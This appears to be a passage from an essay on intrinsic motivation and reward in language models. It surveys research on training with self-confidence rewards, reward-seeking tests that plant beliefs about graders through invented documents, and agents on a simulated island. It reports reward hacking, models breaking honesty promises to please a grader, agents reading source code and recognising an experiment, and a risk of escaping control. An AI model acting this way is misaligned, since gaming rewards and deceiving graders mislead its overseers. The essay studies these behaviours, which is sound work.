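A designer could settle the matter with a fixed test that lists problems and gives each a weight. An AI could have a high score on this test as its final goal, and the orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could too. But it would then be serving an outside standard, and Land thinks intelligence will outgrow such standards. It might also cheat. Omohundro warns that a chess robot built to increase its recorded number of wins could simply change the record. He thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. For chess that means actual wins, but it is much less clear what it would mean for intelligence in general.

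Land could answer that competition is the test of intelligence, because more intelligence is whatever helps an agent defeat its rivals. But then the agent wants to win or survive, and intelligence is again a means to that end. Intelligence isn't always a useful means, either. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and, having less need to process information, digests part of its own brain.

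## Language models trained on their own confidence

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token. It first learns these probabilities from a vast amount of text. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the usual loop. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. The reward signal is 0 until the model finishes, when a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

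This reward is extrinsic. A model that found the answer written down would earn the same reward of 1 as a model that worked it out.

In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, a model answers the same problem several times. A program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two answers out of seven are right, the right ones get +1.58 and the wrong ones −0.63. The program then adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more probable. If all seven are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

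Checkers need correct answers or test programs, which are expensive to produce and don't exist for many tasks. In 2025, several teams tried to train language models without them.

### Confidence as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, kept the training method but replaced the checker with a measure of the model's own confidence, called self-certainty. It measures how far the model is, at each token, from treating every possible token as equally likely, and averages this over the answer:

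$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\; p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here *q* is the question, *o* is the answer, |*o*| is the number of tokens in it, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The last term, *p*, is the probability that the model gives to token *j* at step *i*, after what it has already written. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a single step would score as follows:

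| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

The formula doesn't use the right answer, so a model that gave 97 per cent to a wrong token would also score 2.08. Zhao and his colleagues relied on the observation that models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar problems, and that confident answers are more often correct. They also expected that working through the steps in more detail would make a model more confident in its answer.

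They trained small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba on 7,500 competition maths problems. Each update used 128 problems, with seven answers to each. For comparison, they trained the same models on correct answers. These are the percentages that the model with 3 billion parameters got right on four tests:

| Reward in training | School maths | Competition maths | Writing programs | Predicting a program's output |
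|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Own confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The model trained on its own confidence did nearly as well at maths as the one trained on correct answers, and considerably better at programming, which neither had been trained on. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the confidence reward applies to the whole answer, not only its end. The confidence-trained model began to reason in ordinary language before writing code, without being asked to.

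A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 0.2 per cent to 71.1 per cent on school maths. It probably didn't learn that much arithmetic from the rewards, which contained no information about arithmetic. Before training, it responded with repetitive nonsense, and much of the improvement came from learning to produce a readable answer at all. When the team tried a different model that initially got almost nothing right, its accuracy stayed near zero. Rewarding confidence seems to bring out abilities that a model already has.

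Whether combining the two rewards helped depended on how it was done. Weighting them equally produced a score of 63.2 per cent on competition maths, slightly below rewarding correct answers alone. Training on confidence first and correct answers afterwards produced 67.2 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for two rounds of training on correct answers.

### Votes and self-set problems

The third row of the table comes from another method that needs no checker. The model answers a problem several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Zhao and colleagues took this from TTRL, which Yuxin Zuo and others published in 2025.

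Suppose a model always answers a problem with 12 or 15, and writes 12 in 60 per cent of its attempts. In a group of seven attempts, 12 will win the vote about 71 per cent of the time. Training then makes 12 more common, so it wins more often in later rounds. The model's accuracy on this problem climbs from 60 per cent towards 100 if 12 is right, but falls from 40 per cent towards 0 if 15 is right. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model becomes more consistent in what it already tends to do. It raises overall accuracy only if the model's most common answers are usually right.

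Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and others, has the model write its own problems. One model both sets small programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the code to find the correct answer. The model's reward for setting a puzzle depends on how often it then solves it:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Reward for setting the puzzle |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 |
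| 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 |

Impossible or trivial puzzles get no reward, and among the rest, harder puzzles get more. This comes closer to rewarding growth than rewarding confidence does, because as the model improves, its old puzzles stop being rewarded and it has to invent harder ones. But it rewards difficulty, which isn't the same as progress. A puzzle the model could solve only by guessing among eight possibilities would get a reward of 0.875 every time and teach it nothing, much like a noisy television. The system also still relies on an outside check, because running the code determines whether a solution is correct.

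### Confident and wrong

Rewarding confidence can also train a model to become more confident without being right. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to score the confidence of each answer. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

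The collapse didn't happen when the team measured confidence with the latest version of the model, so that the measure changed as the model trained. They conclude that this prevents the model from exploiting the reward. But it can't be a complete safeguard, because when they had the model maximise its current self-certainty directly, instead of comparing answers within a group, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed too.

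Other measures of confidence did worse. A reward for low entropy, meaning predictable text, led the smaller model to write the same character over and over, whatever the question. Repetition is perfectly predictable, so a model rewarded for confidence can get stuck on it, much as a curious program rewarded for prediction errors gets stuck watching noise. The larger model at first did about as well with the entropy reward as with self-certainty, but then steadily declined. Sheikh Shafayat and others found in 2025 that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself could also come to favour confident wrong answers.

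The successful runs also depended on penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities, as is common in such training. Without the penalty, Zhao and colleagues' model scored 8.1 per cent on the programming test, worse than with no training. The good results come from fairly short training, since one pass through the 7,500 problems takes only about 59 updates. With a model of 7 billion parameters, training collapsed almost immediately under the original settings, and the team had to simplify the instructions, slow down the learning and use more answers per problem. With similar changes, a model of 14 billion parameters reached 77.0 per cent on competition maths, compared with 75.8 per cent for training that used correct answers.

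A small experiment from October 2026 went further and let the model choose its own reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a model with 2 billion parameters questions that were mostly about itself, then asked what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give each answer, and used that number as the reward. Zhong repeated this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another described its own answer as worth "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project and didn't test which features of the design mattered. Still, it shows that a reward may do little to determine how a model turns out when nothing outside the model constrains that reward.

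### A formatting rule called intrinsic

Self-certainty is an intrinsic reward by the definition used so far, because it depends on the model's own state as it answers. Researchers who train language models also use the word much more loosely. Ayoub and colleagues wanted a model to reason more briefly, and gave it this reward:

$$R = \gamma^{K} r^{e} + r^{f}$$

The first part, *r*ᵉ, starts at 1 for a correct answer and shrinks as the number of reasoning tokens, *K*, grows. If γ were 0.999, a correct answer would earn 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.67 after 400. The second part, *r*ᶠ, rewards the model for putting tags around its reasoning and answer so that the checker can find them. The paper calls the first part extrinsic and the second intrinsic.

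Their reason is that only correctness is the actual task, while the tags help the model learn it. They cite Barto and Singh, whose simulated agents also learned better with an extra reward. But a designer wrote the rule about tags, and the rule depends on what the model writes, not on what it knows or how it is learning. It is hard to see how a model would be writing the tags for their own sake.

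*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), helps to explain this usage. It describes extrinsic rewards as directly related to the task and intrinsic rewards as often separate from it. If being separate from the task is enough to make a reward intrinsic, then any extra reward a designer adds counts as intrinsic, and the label describes only the designer's purposes, not the model's.

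### Whether reward becomes the goal

A model may not pursue its reward, even when that reward is intrinsic in the stricter sense. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known experiment in which an agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to pursue the coin.

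The AI researcher Alex Turner made a general argument of this kind in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In the training methods described above, a program uses the reward after the model has acted to strengthen whatever computations led to the action. The model may never observe the reward. Reward therefore explains how the model came to be as it is, as natural selection explains an animal's tastes, but it isn't necessarily what the model wants.

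Turner imagines an agent that has learned to put rubbish away because doing so earned it reward. The agent then discovers a button that would give it reward directly. If the agent cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead of tidy rooms, and the rubbish would stay where it was.

Critics replied that some agents do aim at reward. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions, including how much reward they will bring, and then searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. DeepMind's program MuZero learned to play chess and Go this way. Such an agent is trained with reward, and it also uses predicted reward to make each decision.

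This is a good objection to any claim that reward can never be the goal. But a model-based agent pursues the reward it predicts, and its predictions may be wrong in the same way as the habits of the agent in the video game. If every coin it has seen was on the right, it may predict reward at the right-hand end whether or not there is a coin there. Language models have also read a great deal about how developers train language models, so they can form beliefs about what a grader will reward even if they never see the score. Turner's argument shows that a model can learn from reward without pursuing it, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model does pursue it.

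### Testing models with false beliefs

Such an experiment is difficult because a model trying to please its grader and one trying to do what its developers intend usually act alike. They act differently only when what pleases the grader isn't what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about their graders.

They could have stated the grader's preferences in the instructions, but a capable model might not believe them, or might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. Instead they trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy of the model's training, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. A second copy read the reverse. The quotation marks make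 no difference to how a program runs. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *R* is how often a copy uses feature *f*, such as double quotation marks. In the first term the grader, *G*, prefers the feature and the other party, *D*, does not, and in the second it is the other way round. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

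The method had to set two parties against each other. In an early attempt, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law preferred a certain style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to follow the law. The researchers also tested the finished method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

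They then tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse.

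| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The model had become far more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted, not simply dishonest, since the late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers also tested a model that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version of the same model.

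This is strong evidence that training on a reward can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about the reward, but weaker evidence that reward is the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or only as a means, for example to stop developers from changing it. Their method doesn't distinguish the two. They also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents.

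The effect isn't universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training with a checker. The effect did not appear. This was a training-course project covering one family of models, but it suggests that learning from a checker's scores need not make a model a reward seeker.

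### Why varied training might matter

One possible reason for such differences is how varied the training is. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rewarded attempts. If they are all at one kind of task, training can strengthen a habit specific to that task 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, training can strengthen each task-specific habit only ten times. But working out what the grader rewards could help with every task, so training could strengthen that habit 1,000 times.

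*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model. Even if an AI rarely thinks about reward at first, enough variety in its training can make this way of thinking dominate. Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures which training pressures make a trait, such as a writing style or a tendency to deceive, more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

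Trying to do what the user asks also works in nearly every task, so varied tasks alone don't favour seeking reward over helping the user. Seeking reward has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes or rewards something the user doesn't want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several simple goals that training could favour for similar reasons. For instance, a model that wanted developers to keep and use it would also have reason to score well.

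All these arguments apply to a model trained on its own confidence. It might come to want to solve maths problems, or to write only what it can be sure of, or it might just acquire useful habits, such as reasoning before it writes code. The signal would be intrinsic in all three cases, but confidence would be the model's goal only in the second. The model that added a solved problem to its answers behaved as if it wanted confidence, but a habit that happened to score well could produce the same behaviour.

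Even if a model wanted confidence, it wouldn't be pursuing growth. Zhao and his colleagues aimed to improve reasoning, but they reward the model for how certain it is now, whether or not it has improved. A model that wanted to feel certain would have reason to avoid hard problems, where it has the most to learn.

The method of Højmark and colleagues suggests a test of what such a model pursues. Engineers could teach one copy that its training rewards confident answers while its users prefer cautious ones, and teach another copy the reverse. If both copies wrote what they believed the users wanted, confidence would not be the model's goal, even though it had been its only reward.

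## Language-model agents left on an island without a task

Researchers can also study what a language model pursues by giving it no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a model in control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours and watched what it did.

### Thirty hours with twelve cubes

The agent was Claude Code, an assistant that normally writes and runs computer programs for people, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. The island had platforms of various heights, the tallest named the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It had no score and no way to win. The agent read a list of every object's position, shape and colour rather than seeing pictures, and acted with six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

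Every hour, a program reset the island and cleared the agent's session, so the agent kept only what it had written in its files. One file was a diary of events, and another held knowledge and techniques. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed. Thirteen agents started from identical conditions, each alone on its own copy of the island. The researchers cut them off from the internet and the island's source code. In early trials without this restriction, some agents had read the code, and some had worked out that they were in an experiment and started making notes about its purpose.

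The thirteen agents spent their time differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one of them in the second hour and another only in the thirtieth. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it laid out cubes in the shape of a heart as a memorial. Another agent never climbed onto a platform and drew a new figure on the ground almost every hour, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Agents also rested at times, answering one automatic message after another with a single full stop.

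### Signs of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play drawn from theorists including Johan Huizinga, Gordon Burghardt and Bernard Suits. Suits's definition of a game inspired the first sign.

| Sign of play | Example from the island |
|---|---|
| Adopting unnecessary rules | An agent tried to hop around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground |
| Returning to an activity in new forms | Over many hours, an agent turned a game of throw and catch into juggling with several objects |
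| Make-believe | An agent laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in as the hour hand |
| Acting for no further result, with goals held lightly | An agent took a last walk among scattered cubes that it knew would soon disappear |

A language model acting as judge read the records of these runs and of ten runs with other models, and found 682 episodes with at least one of the signs. The judge was instructed to look for play, which may have inflated the count, but also to ignore anything an agent only talked about and to report no play if it found none.

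One episode is especially relevant to whether the agents did things for their own sake. An agent wrote a program to juggle two cubes, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a cube thrown straight up takes about 2.6 seconds to come back. The agent noticed the problem and worked out that it had mostly been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It withdrew its record, added a pause between throws, and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

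Nobody would have rewarded the agent for this correction or punished it for leaving the record alone. It acted as if only a real success counted, like someone who refuses to cheat at solitaire. But a habit of checking results, which is useful in programming, would explain the correction equally well.

### What the agents learned

The researchers tested whether the agents had become more capable by giving each of them four tasks, with an hour per task. They gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents with empty memory files.

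| Task | After thirty hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-cube towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers. To build a third, an agent had to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. If experience made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 4 times in 100. One new agent built two towers, concluded that this was the maximum, and left to explore. It discovered the rock's effect by accident and returned to build three more towers.

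Thirty hours on the island clearly helped with some tasks. But the other agents had no experience there, so the comparison doesn't show that play teaches more than deliberate practice would. An agent told to spend thirty hours writing a guide to the island might have learned more.

Six of the agents discovered that a cube goes much higher if they throw it while jumping, because it keeps some of the body's speed. The designers didn't know about this rule, which a coding model had added when it wrote the island's program. One agent had found that a cube thrown from the ground rose to 19.6, while one thrown on the way up from a jump reached 32.2. Some of the extra height could have come from letting go higher up. The agent reasoned that if the body's speed mattered, a cube thrown while falling should rise less than expected. It tried this, and the cube reached only 16.3, lower than from the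 ground despite being released higher up.

This agent seems to have been pursuing knowledge, since it designed a test to explain something that puzzled it. The agent that drew figures kept finding new things to draw but never learned to climb, which shows that varied activity needn't lead to much growth.

### Skills in a text file

Since the weights stayed the same, whatever the agents learned had to be in their files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting specific knowledge from three agents' files and running the original and edited versions five times on each task. Without its notes on the rock, one agent typically built two towers instead of six, and its other scores did not clearly change. Without its notes on throwing while jumping, another agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a cube on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back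 to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

Some notes were wrong. One agent had written that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent built taller towers. The agent that never climbed had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about two centimetres, and had advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. This kind of mistake is hard to correct, because an agent that believes climbing is impossible has no reason to try again. When agents were tested on how tall a tower they could build, two experienced agents managed only four cubes, fewer than any new agent.

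Whether the agents grew depends on what counts as the agent. Cloos and colleagues mean the whole system, including its files, and that system contained more knowledge after thirty hours than at the start. The language model itself contained the same knowledge as before. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, consider this a serious limitation because new information reaches "the same, old LLM" only through its prompt. The agents lost everything they had not written down, whereas a person who loses a notebook usually remembers part of what was in it.

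### Whether the prompt supplied the curiosity

The agents' files described them as loving to explore and learn new things, and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." An agent that explored might therefore have been following instructions to play this character.

The researchers ran five more agents with a much shorter prompt that left out this description, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the description wasn't the main cause, although five runs could easily miss a modest effect. The shorter version still included the memory files, which came with advice to mark uncertain beliefs as hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute them. That advice may explain some of the agents' enthusiasm for experiments.

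Changing the model mattered much more. Five agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the full description of a curious character. The judge found about 38 episodes of play per run with Claude Opus 4.7, 22 with Kimi and 15 with GPT-5.5. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported drawing on the ground. Each company's model ran inside a different coding assistant, which may explain part of the gap. But three Anthropic models in the same assistant also differed widely. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play.

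The curiosity therefore seems to have come mostly from the model and its training. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 18 runs in which agents had a memory but no task or body. The models behaved in characteristically different ways, and the study attributes this to their training on human writing rather than to self-awareness.

A prompt can still have a large effect, as *TerraLingua* shows. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes populations of agents, running on an older open model from DeepSeek, that lived on a grid where food was scarce. They died after 100 steps at most, or sooner if they ran out of energy, but could use energy to produce offspring. They could also leave written notes for others to read and revise. The researchers compared three prompts, with five runs of each and a limit of 3,000 steps:

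| Prompt | Steps the population lasted | Notes and other texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

Agents with the encouraging prompt wrote a lot but neglected to find food or reproduce, and their populations soon died out. Agents given only the physical rules still wrote something, but their prompt listed writing as a possible action.

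The two studies are compatible. On the island, nothing competed with exploring, so an agent already inclined to explore could do so with or without encouragement. On the grid, writing took time away from finding food, and the prompt influenced which the agents put first.

### What models report and what they do

Cloos and colleagues often relied on what the agents said to interpret their actions. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such statements match behaviour. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave high scores to explaining code and low scores to counting to a billion. When asked again, they gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.88.

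In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. Models also did somewhat better work on tasks they had rated highly. The correlation between these ratings and another model's assessment of the work was between 0.33 and 0.41, so the ratings account for roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in the assessments.

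Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation. The results fit this, but some have simpler explanations. A model may give a task such as counting to a billion a low rating because it can't do it, and do it badly for the same reason. The choices are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers stopped each model after it named a task and before it started work.

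The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter. People in a survey expected a human to be keen on this and a language model not to be. No language model can walk a dog, so this answer can't reflect a disposition to do the work and probably reflects what people write about animal shelters. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with how motivated people expected a human to be, and at 0.39 with how motivated they expected a model to be.

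The researchers also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence before the task. Promising $1,000 for success raised the ratings, but neither this nor other encouragement reliably improved the work. Telling a model that the task was meaningless, or that its effort would make no difference, lowered the ratings and led to worse, shorter answers. The models may have been obeying the added sentence, taking it as permission to do less.

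Every test took place in a fresh session, so none could show whether paying a model and then stopping leaves it less interested than before, as it did Deci's students. Researchers could test this with agents that have memory files. They could pay some agents for each tower they build in the first ten hours, then stop paying and compare them with agents that were never paid. But a model trained on accounts of Deci's experiments might imitate the students.

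### Playing for its own sake

The agents on the island had almost nothing to gain from their activities, since they had no score to improve and whatever they built was gone within the hour. Their situation resembled the free-choice period in Deci's experiments, except that his students were also free to do nothing. The agents often ended their turns, and whenever one did, a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

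The experiment therefore shows what the agents chose to do when automatic messages kept prompting them to continue, but not that they would have played without being asked. Stopping isn't necessarily a sign of boredom either, because a language model runs only when a program calls it, and it is trained to finish an answer and wait for the user. A more serious problem is that an agent might have treated the automatic message as a request and played to satisfy whoever had sent it. Play would then be a means to approval, which some trained models appear to seek.

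The agents also had no reward signal, unlike the finch and the curious robot. Nothing measured how well a game was going, and no game changed the model's weights. Their favourite activities were still rewards in Schultz's sense, because the agents kept coming back to them, which they did by reading their notes. The agent that drew figures would check a list of its earlier drawings and pick a subject that wasn't on it. Any reward signals that helped form this taste came earlier, when Anthropic trained the model.

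Cloos and colleagues make a good argument that the agents can't just have been repeating examples from their training, because the island was new to them and they learned things there that later proved useful. The games still came largely from human culture, since an agent is unlikely to have invented basketball on its own. But a taste that came from elsewhere can still be a final goal, as the kitten's taste for chasing wool may be.

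Franceschelli and Musolesi, who wrote before the island study appeared, hold that language-model agents have no intrinsic motivation because they work only on inputs from outside. They consider curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning only an "approximate, synthetic version" of intrinsic motivation, since a designer is just giving the program an incentive to explore. In their view, real intrinsic motivation means being interested in a task, or even choosing a task or changing it to make it more enjoyable.

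The agents on the island chose their tasks and changed them. One set out to put the ring on top of the Spire, found that it didn't fit, tried a second platform and finally left it on a third. This counts against the claim that such agents only carry out tasks that someone else gives them, even if they needed a message to keep going. It doesn't show that they enjoyed any of it. Franceschelli and Musolesi connect intrinsic motivation with consciousness, while Cloos and colleagues describe only behaviour and leave open whether the agents have fun. Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking is a reason to be cautious about inferring enjoyment from behaviour.

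Researchers could test whether play matters to an agent without settling whether the agent is conscious. The agents on the island never had to give anything up to play. Researchers could give an agent a task with a limited number of moves and see whether it ever used some of them on a drawing that made success less likely. Both papers give reasons to run such a test somewhere safe. Cloos and colleagues warn that play may conflict with following instructions, and Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that an agent absorbed in a useless but enjoyable task might escape human control.
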